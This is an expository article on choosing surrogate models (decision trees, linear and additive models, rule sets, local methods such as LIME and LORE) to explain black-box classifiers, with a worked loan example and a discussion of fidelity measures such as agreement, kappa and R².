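# Choosing a surrogate model to explain a black-box classifier: fidelity against the effort of extracting knowledge

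## What a surrogate model is and what its choice decides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and normal mail, or loan applications into approvals and refusals. Machine-learning methods build classifiers by adjusting numerical parameters until the outputs fit labelled examples, and the classifiers that predict best often have far more parameters than a person can follow. A black-box classifier is one whose inner workings are either unavailable or too complex to read. A lender that rents a credit model from a vendor, for example, may have no access to its inner workings. Even full access does not always help. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) studied forests that each combine the predictions of 500 decision trees. Anyone with access to such a forest can read one of its trees, but reading all 500 and working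 out their combined effect is much harder.

A surrogate model is a transparent model that someone trains to imitate the black box and then studies in its place. The black box usually goes on making the decisions. The surrogate is for people who have questions about those decisions, and credit is a standard case: as Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, remark, probably nobody asks for a detailed explanation of an approved loan, but a refused applicant wants reasons. (Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, where speed is the point and nobody needs to be able to read the stand-in.)

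Whoever builds a surrogate has to choose among several types of transparent model. The choice determines which patterns in the black box's behaviour the surrogate can reproduce, and how much work it takes to get an answer from the finished surrogate.

### From recorded outputs to a readable model

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, describe the basic method as observing a large set of inputs together with the complex model's outputs, then training a simple model on those observations. Some researchers call this "oracle coaching", with the black box as the oracle.

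In this invented example, which is far too small for real use, a bank's classifier takes three features of an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". An analyst who cannot see inside the classifier runs the features of eight past borrowers through it and records each output.

| Borrower | Income (thousand euros) | Debt (% of income) | Years in job | Black box | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
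| A | 62 | 10 | 8 | approve | yes |
| B | 55 | 45 | 6 | refuse | yes |
| C | 48 | 20 | 1 | approve | no |
| D | 30 | 15 | 7 | approve | yes |
| E | 34 | 25 | 2 | refuse | yes |
| F | 28 | 50 | 9 | refuse | no |
| G | 44 | 30 | 3 | approve | yes |
| H | 25 | 10 | 1 | refuse | no |

A surrogate is judged by how well it matches the black box, not the repayment record in the last column. Borrower C defaulted, but the black box returns "approve" for C, so a good surrogate must also return "approve". Agreement with the black box is called fidelity, as distinct from task accuracy, which is agreement with the repayment record. The black box matches the record in five of the eight cases, so a surrogate that imitated it perfectly would too.

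Now the analyst gives the three features and the black box's outputs to a program that learns decision trees. It might return a tree that refuses applicants whose debt is 40% or more, approves the others if their income is 40,000 or more, and approves those who earn less only if they have five years or more in their job. The tree matches all eight outputs. The analyst can also see that, in the tree, no income makes up for debt of 40% or more, and time in the job matters only for people who earn less than 40,000.

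Eight inputs are too few to establish whether the same holds for the black box. Burkart and Huber define the fitting problem as finding the transparent model that disagrees least, on average, with the black box over a chosen set of inputs. That set is the training data or a representative sample for a global surrogate, and the neighbourhood of a single input for a local one. A close fit shows only that the surrogate resembles the black box on that set.

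### What a reader sees in each family

A sparse linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. "Sparse" means that most of the weights are zero, so the reader gets a short list of features with a direction and a strength for each. One such model for the loan data takes income in thousands, subtracts debt in percentage points, adds years in the job and approves the loan if the result is 17 or more, which matches all eight rows.

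An additive model also sums one contribution per feature, but each contribution can follow a curve or a series of steps, so the reader looks at one small graph or points table per feature. A scoring system is an additive model simple enough to work out by hand. For example, an applicant might get two points for debt below 40%, one for an income of at least 40,000 and one for five years in the job, and be approved with three points. Such scores are common in credit and medicine. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites the APACHE III score for the risk of death in intensive care.

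A decision tree is a flowchart of questions. Every input follows one path from the top question (the root) to an endpoint (a leaf), which holds the output. A reader who cares about one applicant can follow that applicant's path and skip the rest.

A rule set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, each of which can be understood on its own. With two classes, an input gets the positive output if at least one rule applies. The loan version has two rules: approve if debt is below 40% and income is at least 40,000; approve if debt is below 40% and the applicant has five years in the job.

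In a rule list, order matters because the first rule that applies determines the outcome. For example: if debt is 40% or more, refuse; else if income is at least 40,000, approve; else if the applicant has five years in the job, approve; else refuse. These rules are shorter than those in the rule set, but the reader has to remember that the third applies only to applicants not covered by the first two.

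A model-based tree has a small model in each leaf where an ordinary tree has a constant. Here one split would do: refuse at 40% debt or more, and below that approve if income in thousands plus twice the years in the job reaches 40. The reader sees a few groups and a formula for each. Mairhöfer and colleagues include two methods of this type, GUIDE and SLIM, which fit linear models in the nodes of the tree. (The acronym SLIM also belongs to an unrelated method for learning scoring systems, a nuisance for anyone searching the literature.)

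All six surrogates reproduce the eight recorded outputs, but they don't all agree on other inputs. For an applicant with an income of 90,000, debt of 60% and two years in the job, the linear model gives 90 − 60 + 2 = 32, well above its threshold, and approves. The other five refuse. The analyst can settle this case by querying the black box, but there will always be more applicants. Vidal and Ferry call such surrogates empirical because they only have to agree with the original on a finite set of instances. Exact imitation over the whole input space is sometimes possible. Vidal and Schiffer's "born-again trees" compress a forest into the smallest single tree that always gives the same output, but this requires the forest itself, and the search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

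### The trade-off as a formula

A bigger tree can copy more of the black box, and it is also more to read. Vidal and Ferry write the compromise as a minimisation. With $b$ for the black box and $g$ for a candidate surrogate from a family $\mathcal{G}$, it is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, b) + \lambda R(g).$$

$L(g,b)$ measures the surrogate's disagreement with the black box, for instance the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. $R(g)$ measures the surrogate's size, and $\lambda$ is how much extra disagreement the user will accept to make the surrogate one unit smaller.

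In the loan data, let $R$ be the number of leaves. The best four-leaf tree agrees with the black box on all eight borrowers. The best three-leaf tree disagrees on one, the best two-leaf tree on two, and a single-leaf tree, which gives everyone the same output, on four. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the four-leaf tree has the lowest score, 0 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. At $\lambda = 0.15$ its score rises to 0.60, and a two-leaf tree that splits only on debt does better, with 0.25 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.55. The black box is the same in both cases, but the optimal surrogate depends on how users balance fidelity against complexity, as Renftle and colleagues point out. A hard limit can replace the penalty, as in Burkart and Huber's version, which restricts the family from the start, for example to trees of depth three.

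So the minimisation selects one tree from a family of trees, $\mathcal{G}$. It can't be used to decide whether the surrogate should be a tree, because somebody has to choose $\mathcal{G}$ before the minimisation begins.

If we used the formula to choose among all the families at once, $R$ would have to measure leaves, weights and rules on a common scale, which the formula doesn't supply. In the loan example above, the scoring system, decision tree, rule set and rule list are all the same function. Each approves exactly those applicants whose debt is below 40% and who have either the income or the years. Their disagreement with any given black box is therefore identical, and only the penalty could separate them. But the scoring system has three weights, the tree has four leaves, the rule set has two rules, and the rule list has three rules plus a default, and it isn't obvious that two rules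 are easier to take in than three weights.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of objective, with sparsity, tree depth or rule count as alternative penalties. Each penalty applies to a different kind of model. Renftle and colleagues conclude that it can be difficult to choose between types of surrogate because complexity has no universal definition. They mention one candidate that applies to every type, the number of computational steps needed to get an output. However, this measures the machine's work and may be a poor guide to the effort a reader needs to understand the model.

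Comparing the complexity of different families of surrogate models requires a convention for what to count, and that convention includes a judgement about what readers find hard. In their comparison of 12 methods, Mairhöfer and colleagues counted splits for most trees, conditions for rules and coefficients for the linear model. This is reasonable, but it gives odd results in some cases. CTree and MOB both grew trees with constant leaves, yet CTree was counted by its splits and MOB by the conditions in its rules. The choice of unit affects the count: the loan tree has three splits, but nine conditions when written as one rule per leaf. Taken literally, counting splits would also give the model-based tree a size of one, leaving out the two weights in its leaf.

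### Rule extraction in the 1990s

The idea predates the current interest in explainable AI. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on turning trained neural networks into readable rules. They date the first method to 1988 and find that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and revived in recent years. The early motive was much the same as today's. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explaining them.

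Their survey also gave the field its standard taxonomy, which sorts extraction methods along five dimensions:

- the form of the extracted rules, such as Boolean or fuzzy;
- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network;
- portability across network architectures and training regimes;
- the quality of the rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility;
- the computational complexity of the extraction algorithm.

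Later surveys mostly classified methods by translucency. A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit of the network and then combines them. A pedagogical method learns rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone, and an eclectic method mixes the two. Surrogates in the present sense come from the pedagogical branch, since they only need to query the black box.

The clearest early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The algorithm builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. Unlike many earlier methods, it needed no special architecture or training procedure, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it could also work on other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. They tested it on four problems (heart disease, congressional votes and two kinds of DNA sequence),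 limiting each tree to 15 internal nodes, the points where it tests an example. On test data, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of examples. They also predicted the true labels more accurately than trees learned directly from the data by the standard C4.5 algorithm on all four problems, although the difference on one of the DNA problems was not statistically significant. The networks were small by current standards, with one layer of hidden units, but the procedure has hardly changed since. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) then set four requirements for any extraction method: comprehensible results, fidelity, the capacity to scale to large networks, and generality.

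### The three costs of extraction

The 1995 taxonomy already separated the algorithm's work from the readability of its output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, similarly lists parsimony and efficiency as separate qualities of an explanation. Neither scheme has a separate category for the work of getting exact answers from a finished surrogate. Extraction effort, the total work of getting knowledge through a surrogate, consists of building the surrogate, computing answers from it and reading it.

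Building a surrogate takes queries to the black box and computing time to fit the model. TREPAN used at least 1,000 instances, training examples plus new queries, to select each split. Fitting can be slow even when queries take negligible effort. SLIM fits a separate model on each side of every candidate split, and Mairhöfer and colleagues had to cap it at ten splits because of the computation time.

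Computing answers means using the finished surrogate to resolve exact questions, called explanation queries. For example, borrower B might ask whether a debt of 45% was enough for a refusal whatever the other features were. In the loan tree, the first branch alone shows that it was. In the linear model, the answer depends on how high income and years in the job can be. Someone with the same debt, an income of 60,000 and two years in the job reaches exactly 17 and is approved. This is simple arithmetic with three features, but the same question can become a hard search problem in a large surrogate from a model family less suited to such queries.

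Reading the surrogate is the human part of the effort, and the hardest to put a number on. Craven and Shavlik called the comprehensibility of a tree "problematic to measure" and instead counted its internal nodes and the symbols in its questions. These counts canRank trees differently because TREPAN's questions can take an "m-of-n" form, which asks whether at least m of n listed conditions hold, so a single node may contain several conditions. On the voting data, TREPAN's trees averaged little more than half as many internal nodes as C4.5's (11.2 against 20.1), but slightly more symbols (20.8 against 20.1).

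## Deciding which questions the surrogate must answer, and over which inputs

Before fitting a surrogate, the analyst needs to find out what people will ask. A refused applicant wants to know why, and what to do about it. An auditor may have no interest in any single applicant but want to know whether a higher income ever counts against somebody. A surrogate that answers the applicant's questions at a glance can be nearly useless to the auditor, and vice versa.

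*Questioning the AI* (2020) introduced one list of such questions, the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) gives its categories as input, output, performance, how, why, why not, what if, "how to be that" and "how to still be this", plus a category for remaining questions. "How to be that" asks for a counterfactual, the smallest change that would give an input a different output. "How to still be this" asks how far an input can change while keeping the same output. A surrogate trained only on the black box's outputs can't answer some of these questions, such as what data the black box learned from or how often it is right.

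Some guides also pair the categories with techniques. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) includes tree surrogates in its table of pairings, and *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) offers its own pairing as "suggestion only". For choosing between families, it is more useful to try questions on the loan surrogates and examine the answers.

### What each family shows and hides

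Take borrower B again, refused with an income of 55,000 euros, debt of 45% and six years in the job.

Suppose B asks why the loan was refused. In the tree, B's debt alone explains the refusal. In the linear model, B's total is 55 − 45 + 6 = 16, one short of the threshold of 17, and no single feature explains the refusal. The rule set is awkward here because it only has rules for approval. It refuses B because neither rule applies, so a reader has to check both, or every rule in a longer set.

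B then asks what would change the decision. According to the tree, B needs debt below 40%, and no rise in income will help. According to the linear model, either another 1,000 euros of income or one more year in the job would be enough. The two surrogates contradict each other, so the analyst should query the black box before passing on either answer.

The linear model seems better for showing which features matter most, since it has a weight for each one, but the weights rank the features only after the analyst has put them on a common scale. All three weights here are of size one, which suggests a tie. Yet among the eight borrowers debt varies by 40 points and income by 37, while years in the job vary by only 8, so years in the job move the total much less. The tree has debt at its root, which hints that debt is important but doesn't measure how important it is.

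The auditor wants to know whether raising a feature ever hurts. In a linear model, the sign of the feature's weight answers this at a glance, but each feature's effect can only have one direction. If raising income helps in the black box up to 80,000 and hurts above that, the linear surrogate still has a single sign for income. Even before anyone queries the black box, choosing a linear surrogate has ruled out finding this reversal. An additive model with curves can show it. A tree can too, but the reader has to compare leaves to find it, which in a large tree requires a computer.

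The last question is where the classifier's behaviour changes. A reader can see the thresholds directly in a tree or a set of rules. In the linear model, approval begins at an income of 17 plus debt minus years in the job, so the threshold depends on the applicant. The tree's thresholds are less exact than they look. The data on the eight borrowers show only that the debt threshold lies somewhere between 30% and 45%, and the program happened to set it at 40%.

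| Question | Easy to see in | Hard to see in |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most? | rescaled linear models, additive models, scoring systems | trees, rule sets, rule lists |
| Why this output? | trees, rule lists, rule sets (for approvals) | linear models with many weights |
| What would change it? | small trees and rule lists | additive models with many features |
| Does raising this feature ever hurt? | linear and additive models | large trees, rule lists |
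| Where does behaviour change? | trees, rules, additive models with steps | linear models |

A model-based tree splits the difference. Its few thresholds are visible, but inside each leaf the reader is back to weights.

### Fitting a surrogate around one input

B's questions concern one applicant, so the surrogate doesn't have to imitate the black box everywhere. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, give the recipe that local methods share:

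1. Generate a set of inputs near the one to be explained. This is the neighbourhood.
2. Query the black box for its output on each of them.
3. Optionally, give each a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit a transparent model to the inputs, outputs and weights.

The methods differ mainly in steps 1 and 3, which decide what part of the black box's behaviour the surrogate gets to copy.

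The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed. To explain how a classifier labels a text, LIME deletes random selections of its words, queries the classifier on what remains, and fits a linear model with at most $K$ non-zero weights, one per word. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,$$

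where $f(z)$ is the black box's probability for the class on the altered text $z$, $g(z)$ is the surrogate's value, and $D(x,z)$ is the distance from the original text $x$. The width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weights fall off. A small $\sigma$ makes the surrogate very local, and a large one lets distant texts count almost fully.

For some questions, a short list of weights is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, so people could see that something was wrong without knowing a threshold. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

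They also acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring faithfulness on the sampled points and using it to choose the surrogate family for each case, but left that to future work.

LORE uses a decision tree instead of the linear model. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, objected that random sampling ignores how the black box's outputs are distributed in the neighbourhood. If nearly all the sampled neighbours are refusals, for instance, the surrogate can learn little about approvals. LORE therefore generates neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate inputs and keeps the best. Half of the search looks for close neighbours with the same output as the input being explained,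 and the other half for ones with the opposite output. LORE then fits the tree to both sets.

The path that the original input follows through this tree becomes a rule. Among the paths to the other output, those with the fewest conditions that the input fails become counterfactual rules. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule denies the loan to applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule grants the loan to an applicant over 25 who asks for 5,000 or less, and another grants it to a clerk with a car.

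A counterfactual can be useful to an auditor even when the person it describes cannot act on it. Guidotti and colleagues give another example from COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants, in which one of the changes that would reverse a "high risk" output is a different race.

### One tree for several classes

With more than two classes, LIME fits a separate linear model to each. A user who asks "why a tabby and not a tiger cat?" gets two lists of weights, which may rest on different features and seem to conflict. *LIMETREE* (2025) replaces the separate models with one regression tree whose leaves hold estimated probabilities for all the classes of interest. The program adds splits until the average squared error across these classes together falls below a level the user sets. Answers read off the tree are consistent with each other because they come from the same leaves,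 but their fidelity to the black box needs a separate check.

*LIMETREE* lists six kinds of explanation that one tree provides: a picture of its structure, feature importance, logical rules, similar examples, what-if answers and counterfactuals. It describes linear surrogates as limited to feature influence, which is a fair account of what a reader sees. But "limited" is too strong for small cases, since B's counterfactuals above came from a linear model by subtraction alone.

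A pilot study tested the tree on eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. They looked at an image divided into three segments, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, together with either six LIME explanations (two classes per object) or a single tree. Then they answered questions such as how the presence of the cat affects the model's confidence that there is a dog. They got 25% more of the questions right with the tree. Yet all of them rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and the tree difficult or very difficult. *LIMETREE* suggests that they had misread the LIME explanations and were overconfident, but eight people are too few to confirm this. The study also can't separate the effect of using a tree from that of having one explanation instead of six.

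### How far the surrogate should reach

Narrowing a surrogate's coverage makes the classifier easier to imitate, because a boundary that winds across the whole input space can be almost straight in a small part of it. In a smaller region, a surrogate of the same size can have higher fidelity, or a smaller one can have the same fidelity. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this as a three-way trade-off between coverage, fidelity and complexity. Less coverage also means less generality, and a surrogate that is simple and accurate over a tiny region may be too narrow to be useful. Between two surrogates of equal size and fidelity, the one with more coverage is better.

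Users can fix the region, the surrogate's size or its accuracy, and study the other two. For example, they can fix the region and look for the most accurate linear model with at most $k$ weights, or fix $k$ and see how accuracy falls as the region grows.

For their main experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on "half-moons", an artificial two-feature dataset of two interlocking crescents. They picked one input, drew circles of different radii around it, sampled 2,000 points uniformly from each circle, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities) to the network's labels. They didn't weight the points by distance, so the radius alone set the coverage. As the circles shrank, the regression's agreement with the network rose and then levelled off. Its weights also changed, with the first feature's weight going from positive in the largest circle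 to negative in the smaller ones.

So the question "does raising this feature help?" got opposite answers for the same input and the same black box, and both are correct for the range each surrogate was fitted to. Suppose a black box gives approval probabilities of 20%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 80% to applicants with three, four, five, six and seven years in their job. A straight line fitted to the middle three points falls by 10 percentage points a year, while one fitted to all five rises by 10.

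The sign of a weight can also flip by chance, because each random sample gives a different fit. To measure this variation, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates at every radius, each to a fresh draw of 200 points, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the weights and accuracy. As the radius grew, accuracy generally fell, the spread between surrogates increased a little, and the average weight of one feature still changed from negative to positive. An average over 500 fits varies little by chance, so the flip reflects the change of region. Near the crossing, however, the sign from a single surrogate is unreliable.

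They repeated the exercise with decision trees on another artificial dataset, of concentric circles. Without a size limit, the trees kept good fidelity at every radius and became simpler as the region shrank. Similarly, on the one real dataset, which was on diabetes, sparse logistic regression could generally reach higher accuracy in smaller regions and tended to have fewer non-zero weights.

With two-feature toy data, it is easy to draw the boundary and see why the sign flips, but not to tell how often this happens in practice. Two dimensions are also a misleading guide to neighbourhoods in higher dimensions. In a circle, a quarter of uniformly sampled points lie within half the radius of the centre. In a 20-dimensional ball, the share is $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million, so the surrogate learns almost entirely from points far from the input it is meant to explain. Poyiadzi and colleagues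 acknowledge that high-dimensional problems need larger samples and that a sphere may not be the best shape.

Even in two dimensions, a surrogate can fit poorly at the centre of its neighbourhood. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted logistic surrogates around 50 half-moons inputs close to the decision boundary, using normally distributed samples. Only 4.3% of the samples fell in the innermost zone, where the surrogates' squared error was about twice the neighbourhood average.

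The sign problem occurs in real data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, then ran LIME on held-out applicants with two kernel widths, one half the other. A fifth of the weights changed sign. Some of these were probably close to zero, or flipped because LIME samples at random, so the 20% doesn't measure the effect of coverage alone. It is still a large share, and most users never look at the kernel width.

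Feature rankings are also unstable. On census data, Burger found that redrawing the sample from the same neighbourhood changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling columns, which breaks the links between features, changed it in 16% to 20% of cases, although fidelity on held-out neighbours hardly changed.

Using a smaller neighbourhood does not always help. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that linear explanations improved as their neighbourhoods shrank, except on COMPAS, where the model had by far the largest cross-validation error in the study. The suggested reason for the exception is that this model had little local structure to find.

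### Setting the coverage from the question

The auditor's question contains the word "ever", so only a global surrogate can answer it. A local surrogate can answer B's "why?". B's "what would change it?" needs a surrogate fitted over a neighbourhood wide enough to include the changes B could make. If B could pay the debt down to 35%, a surrogate fitted between 43% and 47% does not cover that change.

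A regional surrogate lies between a local and a global one. Amoukou and Brunel group inputs for which the same features matter and give each group one set of importance scores, noting that one could also fit a linear model to each group. A model-based tree has the same form. Regional surrogates suit questions such as "How does the bank treat applicants with little debt?"

Readers need to know which choice was made. Yao and colleagues recommend stating how the neighbourhood was defined, reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

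In *Annexe 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers local and global surrogates good for diagnosing and improving models and for exposing overfitting and bias. But it warns that they often miss the full extent of non-linear relationships and of interactions among many features. On LIME, the ICO notes that the right definition of the neighbourhood "remains unclear" and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations. For people like B, who want to know what they could change, the ICO suggests counterfactual explanations, used alongside other methods because counterfactuals do little to uncover harmful interactions inside the model.

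## Measuring how closely a surrogate imitates the black box

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it imitates the black box, but a figure such as "97% fidelity" means little unless the reader knows how the analyst compared the outputs and on which inputs. Researchers have no agreed standard for either, and Dembinsky and colleagues found the same for evaluations of explanations in general. The online catalogue of the German research centre DFKI lists accuracy, F-scores, squared error, distances and correlations among the measures in use. A higher figure does not always mean closer imitation, because *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses "fidelity" for a loss.

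### Matching labels

The simplest measure is the share of inputs to which both models give the same label. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses it to score its three-level surrogate trees. It suits cases where the black box returns only labels or the question concerns only the decision.

Suppose the bank's black box processes 1,000 new applicants and refuses 50 of them. The analyst runs a surrogate tree on the same applicants:

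| | Tree refuses | Tree approves |
|---|---|---|
| Black box refuses | 30 | 20 |
| Black box approves | 10 | 940 |

The tree agrees with the black box on 970 of the 1,000 applicants, or 97%. But the black box approves 950 of them, so a surrogate that approves everyone would agree with it 95% of the time. The tree's 97% is therefore high mostly because approvals are common.

Measuring agreement separately for each class clearly shows the difference between the tree and the constant surrogate. The tree matches 30 of the 50 refusals, a recall of 60%, and 940 of the 950 approvals, or 98.9%. The constant surrogate matches every approval but no refusals. Balanced fidelity, the average of the two rates, is 79.5% for the tree and 50% for the constant surrogate. If the people asking questions are refused applicants, the 60% recall matters most, because the tree predicts approval for two in five of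 them and so can't explain their refusals.

Another measure is precision, the share of the tree's refusals that match the black box's, here 30 of 40, or 75%. It helps a reader judge how far to rely on a refusal rule taken from the tree. Precision can also be measured for each leaf. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning over decision trees, treats the confidence at each leaf of a surrogate as that leaf's fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box gives the same output.

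Cohen's kappa compresses the whole table into one number by correcting for the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond kappa* gives the ingredients: the observed agreement $p_o$, and the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach if their answers were unrelated but each kept its own share of every label. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The black box refuses 5% of applicants and the tree refuses 4%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.05 \times 0.04 + 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.914$. The observed agreement is $p_o = 0.97$, which gives a kappa of $0.056/0.086$, or about 0.65. The constant surrogate has a kappa of zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data to count a simple rule as a faithful surrogate, so this tree would fail despite its 97% agreement with the black box.

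Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of those agreements were on "yes" and one was on "no", but 0.77 when the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between the two labels. Kappa is therefore useful for comparing surrogates of one black box on one set of applicants. But if one surrogate has a kappa of 0.65 at this bank and another has 0.75 at a bank that refuses half its applicants, the second isn't necessarily the better imitation.

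A more direct way to allow for the easy cases is to measure what share of the constant surrogate's errors the tree removes. The constant surrogate disagrees with the black box 50 times and the tree disagrees with it 30 times, so the tree removes 40% of the errors.

### Matching probabilities

Labels discard information that many black boxes provide. Burger gives the example of two inputs with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, which get the same label. Suppose these are the probabilities that two applicants are refused. A surrogate that returns 0.49 for the first applicant gets the label wrong, although its probability is off by only 0.02. If it returns 0.55 for the second, it gets the label right, although its probability is off by 0.44.

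The usual measure here is the mean squared difference. With $f$ for the black box's probability and $g$ for the surrogate's, on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$D(g,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

$D$ suits cases where people use the probability itself, for instance to set an interest rate. Burger derives an interpretation of it from the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). If the black box's probabilities are correct, the expected Brier score is $(g-f)^2 + f(1-f)$ for the surrogate and $f(1-f)$ for the black box. The difference is $(g-f)^2$, so $D$ is the average extra loss from forecasting with the surrogate instead of the black box. The assumption that the black box is correct only helps interpret $D$, which does not measure how good the black box is.

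A squared difference of 0.03 is hard to judge without knowing how much the black box's outputs vary. R-squared (R²) divides by that variation:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average output on the same inputs. A perfect imitation scores one. A surrogate that always returns the average scores zero, and anything worse is negative. R² also works for outputs that aren't probabilities, such as prices.

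If we code refusals as 1 and approvals as 0, the loan tree's mean squared difference from the black box is 0.03 and the variance of the black box's outputs is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so R² is about 0.37. The same tree therefore has a fidelity of 97% when measured by agreement and about 0.37 when measured by R².

R² divides the surrogate's mean squared error by the variance of the black box's outputs, so it can change even when the surrogate's errors don't. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives an R² of 0.9 if the variance is 0.1, but 0.5 if the variance is 0.02. R² is especially likely to mislead with local surrogates, because a black box's outputs usually vary less in a small region.

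Some analysts compare log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of probabilities. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) does this for surrogates of models that predict death or disability after a stroke. The choice of scale matters a lot for rare events. If the black box returns 0.1% and the surrogate 1%, they differ by only 0.9 percentage points but by 2.3 in log-odds. The difference between 50% and 60% is only 0.4 in log-odds. Log-odds are the better scale if a tenfold error in a small risk is serious, but probabilities are better if only risks near the decision threshold matter.

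### Which inputs the analyst compares

Every measure so far is an average over inputs, so its result depends on which inputs are used. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), which is about attackers copying other people's models, accounts for this in its formal definition of fidelity, which is the probability that the copy's output is similar to the original's for an input drawn from a stated target distribution.

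Suppose the analyst tests the tree on generated applicants, half of whom the black box refuses. If the tree's agreement rates within each class stay at 60% and 98.9%, its overall agreement falls from 97% to 79.5% only because the mix of applicants has changed. In practice the rates would change too, because generated applicants differ from real ones in other ways.

In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) tested how much a surrogate's fidelity depends on how easy the inputs are. Their black box is an image classifier, and each surrogate imitates one of its decisions, such as whether a picture shows a beagle. They first train a small network whose only input is a map of recurring image parts, then condense it into a scorecard that people can add up by hand. The small network's balanced fidelity for beagles was 99.2%, but most of the test pictures that the black box rejected had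 nothing to do with dogs. Fidelity fell to 96.1% when the rejected pictures were all of other breeds, and to 67% when they came from the five classes that the black box places closest to beagles, such as bassets and foxhounds. Of the pictures from those five classes that the black box rejected, the small network rejected 34% and the scorecard only 16%.

The surrogate and the black box mostly disagreed on inputs that the black box scored close to the threshold. Tredowicz and colleagues expect this of any surrogate of a decision, but it is awkward because people ask about these borderline inputs, not the obvious ones.

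The researchers also extrapolated from the measured rates to a case where only one picture in 1,000 showed a beagle. The black box would then agree with only about 9% of the surrogate's beagle labels, because when a class is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false detections than true ones. When the researchers replaced parts of a picture and the black box changed its decision, the small network changed with it in only 2–4% of cases. A surrogate's score on natural pictures was therefore almost no guide to whether it could predict what would change the black box's decision.

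Some synthetic inputs also could not occur in reality. Burger generated variations on census records by adding normally distributed noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the results were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. LIME's own sampler, used on a different set of six features, produced only 0.2% impossible records, but a detector still flagged 36% of its samples as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. High fidelity on such a sample may partly reflect agreement about people who don't exist. Analysts can still test unusual inputs, for example to see how a black box handles them, as long as they don't present the result as fidelity on real applicants.

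For a local surrogate, the analyst has to choose a neighbourhood for scoring as well as one for fitting. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures R² on altered copies of the input. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) fit the surrogate first, then draw test points uniformly from a ball around the input, so they can vary the ball's radius without changing the surrogate. On half-moons data, LIME's fidelity was significantly worse in small balls than in large ones. LIME samples from the whole input space and only weights the samples by distance, and the lines it fitted tended to follow the overall boundary instead of the nearby one.

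This seems to contradict the experiments of Poyiadzi and colleagues, where fidelity rose as the region shrank. But they fitted a new surrogate for each region, while Laugel and colleagues scored one surrogate at several radii.

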